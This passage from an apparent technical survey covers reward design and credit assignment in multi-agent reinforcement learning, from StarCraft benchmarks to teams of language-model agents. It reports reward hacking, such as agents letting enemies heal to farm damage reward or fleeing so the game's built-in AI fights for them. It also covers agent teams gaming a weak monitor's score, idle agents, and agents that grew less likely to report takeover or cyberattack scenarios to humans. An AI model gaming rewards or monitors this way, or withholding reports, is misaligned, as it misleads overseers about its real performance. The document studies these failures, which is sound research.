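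In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models similar problems in a simplified text format and found systematic failures that resemble those of a runaway optimiser. The models could generally keep one quantity within its limits, but they often failed when they had to balance more than one. The format removed the spatial part of the task, so confusion about positions on a board cannot explain these failures.

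A test with few training runs can also miss rare failures. Pihlakas saw DQN do notably well in 95 per cent of trials and fail badly in the other 5 per cent. If an algorithm fails in one training run out of twenty, an evaluator who trains it ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

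## Paying a team for partial progress

Leike and colleagues deliberately left requirements out of their gridworld rewards. In a battle game, by contrast, the designer can state the whole objective, which is to win. But an untrained team almost never wins, so it would learn as little from a reward for winning alone as Urgun and Gungor's chefs learned from points for deliveries alone. Designers therefore reward intermediate steps, and those rewards become a proxy for winning.

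NetHack, a single-player dungeon game, is an extreme case. Wins are so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead, as Dharna and colleagues explain. The score counts things like monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

Teams can also do badly when they get no reward for partial progress. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+* (Kim, 2022) tested teams in battles where they had to work out sub-tasks that earned no direct reward. Recent algorithms did well in battles similar to those in the earlier benchmark but poorly when they had to attack, even with much longer training. Extra exploration improved their performance.

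### A reward made mostly of damage

The best-documented multi-agent case is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle against a scripted army and sees only what is near that unit. The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. The stated goal is a high win rate.

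SMAC has an optional sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Most researchers use the default, which Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) describe in *SMAClite*. The whole team receives one point for each point of health or shield it removes from the enemy, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. If the enemies start with $H$ points of health and shields and there are $n$ of them, the return is

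$$20 \times \frac{\text{damage} + 10 \times \text{kills} + 200 \times \text{win}}{H + 10n + 200},$$

where "win" is 1 or 0. The scaling is meant to make 20 the maximum.

In a scenario called MMM2, ten units controlled by agents face eight marines, three marauders and a medivac (a flying healer). The enemies have 885 points of health in total, at the usual StarCraft II values of 45 per marine, 125 per marauder and 150 for the medivac. A clean victory earns 885 for damage, 120 for kills and 200 for winning, or 1,205 in all. When the total is scaled to 20, damage accounts for 14.7 points and winning for only 3.3.

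These weights make the reward hackable even without healing, because a team that never wins can get a higher return than one that wins most of its battles. A team that always kills every enemy except one marauder and then loses gets a return of 14.4. A team that wins six battles in ten, and kills only five marines in each of the other four before it dies, averages 13.8.

The default reward also doesn't penalize the team for losing its own units. In another scenario, three ranged units learned to beat five close-combat enemies by alternately retreating and shooting. Once few enemies remained, they retreated less carefully, which Michalski and colleagues attributed to the lack of any penalty for dying.

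Other designs give victory more weight. A tutorial for TorchCraft, a research platform for the original StarCraft, recommends 0.5 points for a win, plus 0.25 times the fraction of enemies killed, 0.125 times the fraction of friendly units surviving and 0.0625 times the fraction of enemy health removed. If winning means killing every enemy, a victory earns at least 0.81 and a defeat less than 0.44. A team that always loses narrowly can still outscore one that wins a quarter of its battles and achieves nothing in the rest, but this is less of a concern than with SMAC.

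### Letting the enemy recover

Units of the Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races, have shields that recharge if the units go a while without being attacked. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues, in an account published in 2026, that SMAC teams learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shield recover and then damaging it again, when they could have finished the unit off.

A similar exploit appeared in SMAClite, a copy of SMAC that Michalski and colleagues wrote to run without StarCraft II. Its reward counts all damage from attacks and ignores healing. On MMM2, teams trained with VDN, QMIX or MAPPO (a version of PPO with a centralised critic) approached a return of 25. The MAPPO team that Michalski and colleagues examined averaged 24.63. It left the enemy healer alive until last and stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that the healer could restore them. The healer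 cannot heal itself, so the team could not earn extra reward by letting it recover.

A return of 24.63 corresponds to about 1,484 points before scaling. If the team won every battle, its damage exceeded the enemies' total starting health by about 279 points, or almost a third. That extra damage earned more than the 200 points for winning.

Delay limits this kind of farming. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of waiting reduces the value of the reward still to come by 1 per cent. If 500 points remain, the team gains from waiting only while the healer restores more than about 5 points a step. Battle, a large team game from Farama, also makes farming possible, since agents earn 0.2 for attacking an opponent and wounded agents slowly recover. But a hit removes 2 points of health, which take 20 turns to grow back, so farming yields much less.

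The exploit in SMAClite works only if the whole team takes part. Because the reward is shared, a single marine that shot the healer early would end the extra reward for everyone, including itself. A central controller with the same reward would also keep the healer alive to collect more of it, so the exploit was not a failure to coordinate.

It is less clear whether the exploit also lowered the true return. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Michalski (2023) shows the team winning a battle with two marines and its own medivac alive, and explains that the researchers kept the exploit because it was "an interesting interaction". Prolonging a fight presumably adds some risk of losing it, but the published results report returns, not win rates. The exploit more clearly damages the measurement, because a researcher who compares algorithms by return on MMM2 may rank a team that is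 good at farming above one that is good at fighting.

However, a return above 20 does not always indicate strategy. A team defending a corridor averaged a return of 20.25 against zerglings, which regain health without a healer.

### What SMAC pays when an enemy heals

Michalski writes that farming the healer does not occur in the original SMAC, because enemy healing there brings a negative reward. But Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) report in *SMACv2*, a revised version of the benchmark, that they fixed a bug through which enemy healing could earn the agents reward. A proposed code change to SMAC titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal" supports their account. It is still marked as open in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, a copy of the project's list of reported problems.

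SMAC's public code explains the disagreement. At each step, it subtracts the enemies' current health and shields from what they had one step earlier, and adds any bonuses for kills. By default, it then takes the absolute value of the result. Suppose a team does 30 points of damage while an enemy healer restores 10. The reward is 20, so healing has reduced it by 10, as Michalski and colleagues describe. If nobody shoots while the healer restores 10, the result is −10, and the absolute value makes the reward +10, which is the bug Ellis and colleagues describe. The absolute value also explains how regeneration can push SMAC's episode returns above 20, as Michalski and colleagues mention, since plain subtraction could never produce a return that high.

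The size of the error is easiest to see with one enemy that has 100 points of health. The team hits it for 50, it heals 50, and the team then destroys it. Leaving out the bonuses and the scaling, the rewards are:

| Rule | Hit for 50 | Heals 50 | Destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for damage (SMAClite) | 50 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| Pay for net change (SMAC with the positive-only setting off) | 50 | −50 | 100 | 100 |
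| Pay the absolute value of net change (SMAC's default) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Each further round of hitting and healing adds 50 to the reward under the first rule, nothing under the second and 100 under the third. Turning off the positive-only setting also makes SMAC penalize the team for damage to its own units.

Samvelyan's account describes early training, and the behaviour is consistent with a reward for damage. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers later patched the shield exploit. The released default still leaves a similar incentive, because shields recharge during lulls in the fighting and the absolute value turns that recovery into reward. Setting the reward for healing steps to zero would not be enough to fix this. The total in the example would then be 150, and agents would still gain reward by hitting, waiting and hitting again.

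### From net change to a potential

Rewarding net change in the enemy's health stops the farming because the total reward depends only on the enemy's starting and ending health. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the health the enemy is missing in state $s$. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so the rewards along any route that returns the enemy to its starting health add up to zero.

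With discounting, an agent could still gain a little reward by repeating a cycle of hits and healing. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a hit that adds 50 to the reward now and healing that subtracts 50 one step later are together worth $50 - 0.99 \times 50 = 0.5$.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) closed the gap in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. One of their motivating cases was a simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles. Their remedy, *potential-based shaping*, adds the reward

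$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for the task itself. The function $\Phi$, called the potential, can be any score attached to states. In the example, the hit now earns $0.99 \times 50 = 49.5$. Healing on the next step costs 50, which discounting reduces to 49.5, and the two cancel exactly.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

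The potential of each state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the team arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agents can't change because they don't control the starting state. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero by itself as long as the potential is bounded.

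Rewarding net change alone, as in the table, gives the team 100 points for destroying the enemy and would give it 50 for losing with the enemy at half health. Full potential-based shaping adds the condition at the end of the episode, which takes those 50 points back on the last step and leaves only the reward for the task, here the reward for winning.

This reverses the ranking of the two imaginary teams on MMM2. If the designer treats damage and kills as a potential and gives a reward of 200 for a win, the team that never wins averages zero from the task and the other averages 120, before discounting. The designer must also reset the potential when time runs out, or a team could earn reward by being far ahead at that point.

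Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping is the only safe form for a designer who doesn't know the environment. For any other shaping reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state, there is some task in which adding it makes the best policy score lower than another policy. Other forms may be safe in particular games, but the designer has to check that they are.

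### Several learners, same equilibria

In a team, each agent $i$ may have its own potential $\Phi_i$. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of the game unchanged. The telescoping sum gives a short proof. For every joint policy $\pi$, agent $i$'s expected return with shaping is

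$$U_i'(\pi) = U_i(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi_i(s_0)\big],$$

where the average is over the possible starting states. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on $\pi$. If agent $i$ could not gain by switching to another policy before shaping, it cannot gain afterwards, because both returns have moved by the same amount. The argument works in both directions, so shaping neither creates equilibria nor removes them. It also makes no assumption about what the agents can see, so it holds when each acts on its own observations.

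The shaped and unshaped rewards rank all joint policies identically, which makes them "unhackable" with respect to each other in Skalse and colleagues' terms. This is one of the few ways to reward progress without creating a new loophole. Ritz and colleagues imitated this form in their factory rewards.

The theorem does not establish which equilibrium the agents will learn. Devlin and Kudenko showed that, for agents that store their value estimates in a table, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial values of those estimates. In their experiments, shaping changed how the agents explored and could change the joint policy they converged to.

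The parcel robots show how much this can matter. They share a reward for scans, and both "always deliver" and "always pass" are equilibria. Suppose each robot passes a quarter of the time. Delivering then earns 3.25 on average and passing earns 2.25, so both robots should drift towards delivering. The designer then adds a potential worth 1.5 points for standing at the hand-over point. A robot that passes collects the 1.5 points on arrival and loses them later. Until the robots have learned about the later loss, passing appears to earn 3.75, so both pass more often. Once each passes more than three-eighths of the time, passing earns more scans than delivering, even without the bonus. The robots will therefore keep passing after they learn that the bonus is temporary, and deliveries fall from 4 to 0.

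This is consistent with the theorem, since joint passing was already an equilibrium before the shaping. A well-chosen potential can instead move agents away from a bad equilibrium. In the divided kitchen, a potential based on onions in the pot could help the chefs leave the equilibrium in which both stand idle. The designer needs to know in advance which joint behaviour to encourage, and a plausible guess about what counts as progress can be wrong.

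### When the final reward is wrong

Shaping preserves the ranking of joint policies, so it also preserves any mistake in the reward it is added to. SMAC provides an example in which that underlying reward seemed sound. Foerster, one of its designers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without shaping. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the teams were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning system controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over the units and fought fairly competently.

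Dharna and colleagues place this after the patch for the shield exploit, but Foerster describes it as happening in the first experiments. Neither account involves a reward for partial progress. The teams earned the reward for winning, but the designers wanted the agents themselves to do the fighting, and the reward did not depend on who gave the orders.

Potential-based shaping could not have fixed this, because it would have shifted the return of every joint policy by the same constant, leaving the ranking of policies unchanged, including those that left the area. A potential based on damage might even have helped the agents discover the trick, since the built-in AI would have started earning shaping rewards for them soon after they left. Samvelyan and colleagues instead changed how the environment handled its boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened. The released benchmark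 also gives agents modified copies of the game's units that do not automatically attack nearby enemies.

A reward for winning can also favour behaviour that is harder to classify, because a tactic can be the intended solution in one benchmark and unwanted in another. Banelings are units that run at their targets and explode. Ellis and colleagues found that, when the enemy had many banelings, agents learned to spread out and hide in the corners, where they could win if the banelings blew themselves up. In the original SMAC, one scenario is designed to teach agents to spread out against banelings. SMACv2 generates its armies at random, and its designers limited banelings to about one unit in ten so that it would test a wider range of skills.

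Researchers want to know whether agents can coordinate based on what each one observes, and even the win rate is a proxy for that. Ellis and colleagues trained SMAC teams whose members could see only the time step and their own identity number. These agents could do little more than replay a memorised sequence of actions, yet they learned a good policy on all but four maps. The original scenarios start the same way every time, so a fixed routine often works. On SMACv2, which randomises armies and starting positions, teams with the same restriction learned no good policy on any map.

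## Dividing a team's reward among its members

Potential-based shaping rewards a team for progress, but it doesn't identify the member responsible. In the StarCraft battles, every unit receives the same reward at each step, whether it killed an enemy or stayed out of range. *Credit assignment* means working out which actions by which agents caused a result.

*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) separates credit over time from credit between agents. Many algorithms update a policy in proportion to an action's *advantage*, the amount by which it beat the expected return. Under a shared reward, an agent's advantage is the sum of a part due to its own contribution and a part due to its teammates. Kapoor and colleagues treat the teammates' part as noise, but it isn't all noise when one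 agent's work makes another's reward possible, as with the onion supplier and the cook. A good division of the reward has to remove the noise and still credit an agent for helping its teammates earn reward.

### Two requirements for a local reward

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer asked how to reward each member of a large group so that the group does well on a team score $G$. They looked for reward functions with two properties.

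The first is *alignment*, which they call being "factored". Whatever the other agents do, a change in one agent's action must raise both its own reward and $G$, lower both, or leave both unchanged. At a Nash equilibrium of an aligned system, no agent can therefore raise $G$ by changing only its own action. A different joint action may still give a higher $G$, as in the example of the two idle chefs.

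The second is *learnability*: the agent must be able to detect its own effect on its reward. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define it as a signal-to-noise ratio. In simplified form, for an agent choosing between actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$ with reward $r_i$, it is

$$\frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[r_i \mid a_i] - \mathbb{E}[r_i \mid a_i']\,\big|}{\sqrt{\text{average variance of } r_i \text{ when the agent's action is fixed}}}.$$

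Alignment and learnability tend to conflict. A shared reward is perfectly aligned, but it becomes harder to learn from as the team grows, because it also depends on every other agent's actions. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to paying employees in stock options, which works better in a small company than in a large one, where employees can't see their own effect on the share price. Rewarding each agent for its own output makes learning easy but can be badly misaligned.

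### The difference reward

A *difference reward* is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent's contribution:

$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $c_i$ is a fixed default action, often doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him.

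The proof of alignment takes one line. Hold the other agents' actions fixed and let agent $i$ switch from $a_i$ to $a_i'$. The subtracted term doesn't contain agent $i$'s action, so it cancels:

$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

When an agent changes its behaviour, its reward changes by exactly as much as the team's. This still holds after averaging over the other agents' behaviour, so the Nash equilibria are the same as under a shared reward.

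Suppose six warehouse robots each choose an aisle. In aisle 1 they get in each other's way, so $n$ robots there produce $n(8-n)$ items between them. Each robot in aisle 2 produces 1.5 items.

| Robots in aisle 1 | Output of each robot there | Team total | Difference reward of each robot there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9 | – |
| 1 | 7 | 14.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 19.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 19 | 1 |
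| 5 | 3 | 16.5 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | −3 |

If each robot's reward is its own output, aisle 1 always gives it a higher reward. Even the sixth robot to enter produces 2 items there, compared with 1.5 in aisle 2, so all six go in and the total is 12.

The difference reward also counts the harm a robot does to the others. A fourth robot in aisle 1 produces 4 items but reduces the output of each of the other three by one item, so its difference reward is 1. It would earn 1.5 in aisle 2, so it chooses aisle 2. Each of the three robots already in aisle 1 earns 3 and has no reason to leave. The total is 19.5, the highest possible.

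"Dividing" the reward is slightly misleading, since the six difference rewards add up to 13.5, not 19.5. Training a central controller on their sum would also be a mistake, because the sum is highest, at 16, when two robots are in aisle 1, and the team then produces only 18 items. Difference rewards give the right incentive to agents that each change their own action, but can give the wrong incentive to a group that learns to change actions together.

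### How much the learning signal improves

Three robots in aisle 1 would also be an equilibrium under a shared reward, so the argument for using difference rewards instead is that robots can learn from them more easily. Suppose the warehouse has ten such groups of six, and one robot is trying to learn which aisle is better while every other robot picks its aisle at random. Choosing aisle 1 adds half an item on average to either reward. The total for the whole warehouse has a standard deviation of about 6.4, while the robot's difference reward has a standard deviation of about 1.6, because the output of the other nine groups cancels. The number of trials needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the robot needs roughly 16 times as many under the shared reward. With a hundred groups, it needs about 165 times as many.

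Tumer and Wolpert measured the effect on a harder problem. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device, and the group had to find a subset of devices whose errors averaged close to zero. With 100 agents and 200 steps, agents trained on the shared score had difficulty learning. Agents did best with a variant called the *aristocrat utility*, which subtracts the average score across all the agent's possible actions rather than the score for one default action. With 1,000 agents, it beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty. Each agent made a single yes-or-no choice at each step, which is much easier than a task in which early actions affect later ones.

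In longer tasks, removing one action isn't enough, because teammates have already reacted to it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* therefore proposes resetting everything the agent's actions affect to a fixed value. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that combining difference rewards with shaping can speed up learning, but warns that arbitrary bonuses for individual agents can encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions.

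### Estimating what would have happened

In the aisle example, the designer has a formula for the team's output with one robot missing. In most tasks, the designer has to rerun the simulator without the agent or train a model to predict the result.

The best-known learned version is *COMA*, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A centralised critic estimates the team value $Q(h, a)$ of a joint action. Agent $i$'s advantage is then

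$$A_i(h, a) = Q(h, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(h, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).$$

The second term is a *counterfactual baseline*, the average value over the agent's own possible actions with its teammates' actions held fixed. It has the same form as the aristocrat utility but uses a learned estimate instead of the true score.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the direction of learning on average. The policy update weights each action by $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make the action more likely. For any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the action the agent took,

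$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The baseline affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, and a bad baseline can increase it. COMA also depends on its critic, which has no evidence that an action matters if the team has never received a reward for it.

With language-model teams, every extra run takes additional compute to generate text. *COSAC* (2026) extends the aristocrat utility to teams that act in a fixed order. It fits a simple regression to existing runs and uses it to estimate the rewards for alternative actions, without calling the environment or the grader again.

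### Agents that stop contributing

A shared reward can produce *lazy agents*, which do almost nothing. If one agent learns something useful first, the other agent's exploration mostly disturbs it and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to keep still. Sunehag and colleagues described this problem in 2017 when they introduced value decomposition networks, which address it by splitting the team value into a local score for each agent.

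The same behaviour appeared in language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents that take turns on mathematics problems, with one planning and the other carrying out the steps. Both agents run on the same model with different instructions and receive the same credit for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked attention to its message and recorded how much the model's prediction of the next message changed.

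Under ReMA, an existing training method, the second agent often sent blank messages or summarised what the planner had written, and its influence fell almost to zero. The pair scored 75.0 on a set of 500 problems before training and 74.4 after. A trained pair based on a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.0 over seven benchmarks, while a single agent trained alone averaged 55.1.

The training algorithm was part of the cause. ReMA divides the update from each attempt by its number of turns, to stop long conversations from dominating. If two attempts succeed, one in two turns and one in six, each turn of the short attempt gets three times the weight, other things being equal. A blank message helps to keep a conversation short. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a short failed attempt gets a larger penalty than a long one, although they say the penalty is smaller. The bias towards short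 conversations therefore comes only from successful attempts.

Their remedy drops the division by turns and adds a reward for influence on the next message, averaged over similar messages in other attempts. It also lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The average score over seven benchmarks rose to 58.4. Removing any one component lowered the score on all four benchmarks where they tested this, though on the smallest benchmark the changes amount to one or two problems. The influence reward is itself a proxy, because an agent can also influence its partner by misleading it, although the reward for a correct final answer limits this.

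Most idling of this kind isn't specification gaming by the tests used earlier, because a central controller with the same reward would use both agents if that helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) nevertheless lists it among five reward-hacking failures. It also lists a clearer case of specification gaming, in which a coordinating agent with a bonus for running helpers in parallel starts helpers that do no useful work. The developers of the model Kimi K2.5 added a reward term to counter this.

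### Credit for being present

One way to stop rewarding idle agents is to check what the team would have achieved without them. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* with a "Thinker" that writes out its reasoning and a "Solver" that reads it and answers. The Solver also attempts each problem alone. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward for the solo attempt, so the Thinker gets nothing when the Solver would have been right anyway.

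With one common training algorithm, role-specific credit beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five benchmarks. The gains on the benchmark closest to the training data were small, between 1.0 and 2.2 points. On the other benchmarks, results ranged from a 15-point gain to a 12.5-point loss, both on the same 40-question test. The method also used extra calls to the grader, so the comparison doesn't control for compute. Li and colleagues consider role-specific credit useful but not always the best choice.

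Crediting a component merely for being present when the team succeeds can reward harmful components. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) studied teams whose models stay fixed while their written instructions, or "skills", are improved, and planted harmful skills in them. An earlier method judged each run on its own, so it rewarded a harmful skill whenever the team succeeded in spite of it, and it left the team worse than it started. Running each question several times and comparing the runs agent by agent gave every planted skill a credit of the correct sign and restored the team's score to its level with clean skills.

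Shared credit can work well, however. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents, each made up of a "CEO" and the specialists it hires, across 147 environments. All the agents use one model, and every piece of text the organisation produces receives the same credit, with no estimate of who contributed what. Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent, and the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. Large training batches may have averaged out much of the noise from shared credit. A rising team score doesn't show that every specialist was useful. Giving a single agent as much text to think with as an organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisations' advantage.

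In two of three test scenarios, involving a takeover and a cyberattack, agents trained with the collective reward became less likely to report the problem to humans as training went on, although they almost always refused to take part. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but they did not test that explanation separately.

### When helping costs the helper

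In the examples so far, the idle agents had nothing to lose by working. If effort lowers an agent's reward and the benefit is shared, the agent can earn more reward by idling. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game based on this problem. Two agents must each choose from a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can find out which one, by making a query. To do so, the partner gives up $k$ points and the chance to earn 0.35 on its own task.

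In the controlled version, the partner follows a script and the team succeeds only if the agent makes the query. Success is worth 1 point in total, of which the agent receives a share $\alpha$. The query therefore pays the agent only if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

When each agent receives half of the team's reward, an agent gains from making a query only if the penalty for it is below 0.15, although the pair as a whole would gain at any penalty below 0.65. A difference reward removes this conflict by giving each agent its full effect on the total, as if its share $\alpha$ were 1. This is possible in a simulator because the agents' rewards don't have to add up to a fixed amount.

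Several models followed the formula closely. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried just below the threshold, queried in 68.9 per cent of cases at the threshold and always queried just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 queried in 46.3 per cent of the cases where doing so reduced its own payoff, and Fable 5 in 97.9 per cent, though both could work out which option gave the higher payoff. Some of their written explanations acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner safe. These models had not been trained on the game, so their behaviour may reflect general training in helpfulness, whose effect could fade with long training on the private payoff.

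### Hidden gifts

Credit is especially hard to assign when teammates cannot see the helpful act. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards isolated this difficulty in a four-by-four grid. Two agents each have a locked door, but they share one key. An agent that opens its door receives 0.5 points. If both doors are open, each agent receives another point and the episode ends. To earn that extra point, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other.

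An agent isn't penalized for dropping the key, but the reward comes later and only if the partner finds the key and uses it. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it. An agent that picks up the key can't tell whether its partner left it there, which is why Malenfant and Richards call the drop a "hidden gift". They named the task "Manitokan", after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

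The nine algorithms tested included COMA, VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and plain policy-gradient agents, all with memory. Each had ten training runs of 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel copies of the grid, with at most 150 steps per episode. After training, the agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random, whichever algorithm they used. MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key. Agents trained with VDN and QMIX stopped dropping the key and either held it or avoided it, so even their individual rewards collapsed.

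Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Showing each agent its own last action helped only the plain policy-gradient agents, which then opened both doors far more often than random agents. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. The successful agents seem to have used the order of events. They did about as well with their last eight actions as input as with only the last one, but their success fell almost to zero when the researchers shuffled the eight actions.

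Malenfant and Richards then changed the rewards for the agents that could see their last action:

| Change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| A bonus of 1 for the first drop after opening one's door | The agents learned to cooperate faster |
| A penalty for each step spent holding the key after opening one's door | The agents seemed to avoid the key |
| Small random rewards that fade during training | Success fell sharply |
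| Individual rewards only | No collective success |
| Collective reward only | Much less collective success |

The bonus works roughly like a difference reward. Without the drop, the partner would lose 1.5 points and the agent 1, so the drop deserves credit for 2.5. Agents could avoid the penalty by dropping the key promptly, but they learned to stay away from the key instead, the same side effect that the penalties had in Ritz's factory.

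COMA's failure is the most surprising, because its baseline should compare dropping the key with keeping it. But its critic can learn the value of a drop only from episodes in which the drop led to success, and these were rare. Malenfant and Richards also found that COMA's training became unstable before it collapsed. VDN and QMIX may have failed for another reason. Both rely on learning action values, and a DQN agent alone in the grid, with one key and one door, never got above 50 per cent success. Policy-gradient and PPO agents solved that version, so part of what looks like poor credit assignment between agents may be difficulty learning from rare rewards.

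Even the successful agents varied widely during training. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation with a "self-correction" term, an additional update based on the collective part of the reward that was larger when the agent was more certain of its final action. Over 26,000 episodes, it gave the steadiest results of the variants they tried. A rival method that anticipates the partner's learning was typically about as successful but less stable, and it needs access to the partner's policy. Self-correction doesn't need that access, but the designer has to know which part of the reward is individual and which is collective.

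Keeping the key counts as a failure of learning and coordination under the central-controller test, because a single controller trained on the same rewards would have an incentive to drop it. The pair earns 3 points with both doors open and 0.5 with only one open.

### A well-divided wrong score

The proof of alignment does not show that $G$ is the right score. Suppose all the items in aisle 2 are faulty, and each one that leaves the warehouse costs the company as much as a good item earns. The team score still counts every item as 1. Robots that maximise their own output all go to aisle 1 and produce 12 good items, for a true value of 12. Under difference rewards, three robots produce 15 good items and three produce 4.5 faulty ones. The score rises from 12 to 19.5 while the true value falls to 10.5, so improving credit assignment has made the team more effective at gaming the score. If the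 score subtracted the faulty items, the same method would send five robots to aisle 1, for the best possible true value of 13.5.

In Malenfant's text game, the team score rewarded the wrong thing because it favoured guessing over making queries. A pair that guessed correctly and did its own tasks scored 1.00, while a pair that made both queries scored 0.55. When an automatic method rewrote the instructions of the model Muse Spark 1.1 to maximise the team's score, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent and queries fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions exploited the fact that the unsafe option in these games always had the highest visible value. When Malenfant changed this pattern in two different ways, success fell to 12.5 per cent in one case and zero in the other.

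Malenfant's repair, called CREDIT, trained on pairs of games that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so guessing from appearances could not work. It also used counterfactual comparisons, replaying the game without a given query and crediting that query with the difference it made. All five models tested this way kept making queries whichever pattern the game followed, though the smaller open models often failed to use the answers.

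Park's Stanford student project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, tested directly whether the way a team divides a flawed reward affects gaming. Park trained teams of three language-model agents to write code together. The reward came from a smaller model, the monitor, which read the agents' conversation and code but never saw the tests. The gap between the monitor's score and the share of programs that passed the tests measures how much the reward overstated the team's performance. Each figure below is an average over five training runs, measured on 50 problems outside the training set.

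| How the agents receive credit | Programs that pass | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Every agent gets the team's score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The monitor grades each agent separately | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit, as in COMA | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Counterfactual credit coincided with the least gaming here, the opposite of the warehouse example. The kind of error the monitor made may explain this. It gave failing programs an average score of 0.61, against 0.73 for working ones, and praised things like discussion and peer review. To calculate an agent's credit, Park generated a replacement for that agent's contribution and subtracted the score the team would have received with the replacement. A replacement that sounds equally cooperative earns the same undeserved points, so the subtraction removes them. In the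 warehouse, by contrast, the faulty items count towards the score only if a robot fetches them.

However, as Park describes the update, an agent's credit multiplies the team's advantage instead of replacing it, so the experiment isn't a clean test of difference rewards. If an agent makes a below-average attempt even worse, both numbers are negative, and their positive product reinforces what the agent did. Park also gives no test results for the team before training, and no method improved on the held-out problems between the middle and the end of training. Counterfactual credit may therefore have done more to prevent damage than to teach the agents to program. The project used one pair of models and one kind of task.

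## Individual rewards that produce a bad group outcome

In the warehouse with two aisles, robots rewarded for their own output crowded into aisle 1 and produced less than they could have. Their rewards counted real items and had no loophole. The robots were in a social dilemma, where each agent's own reward favours actions that leave the group worse off.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the agent's reward and then its partner's.

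| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

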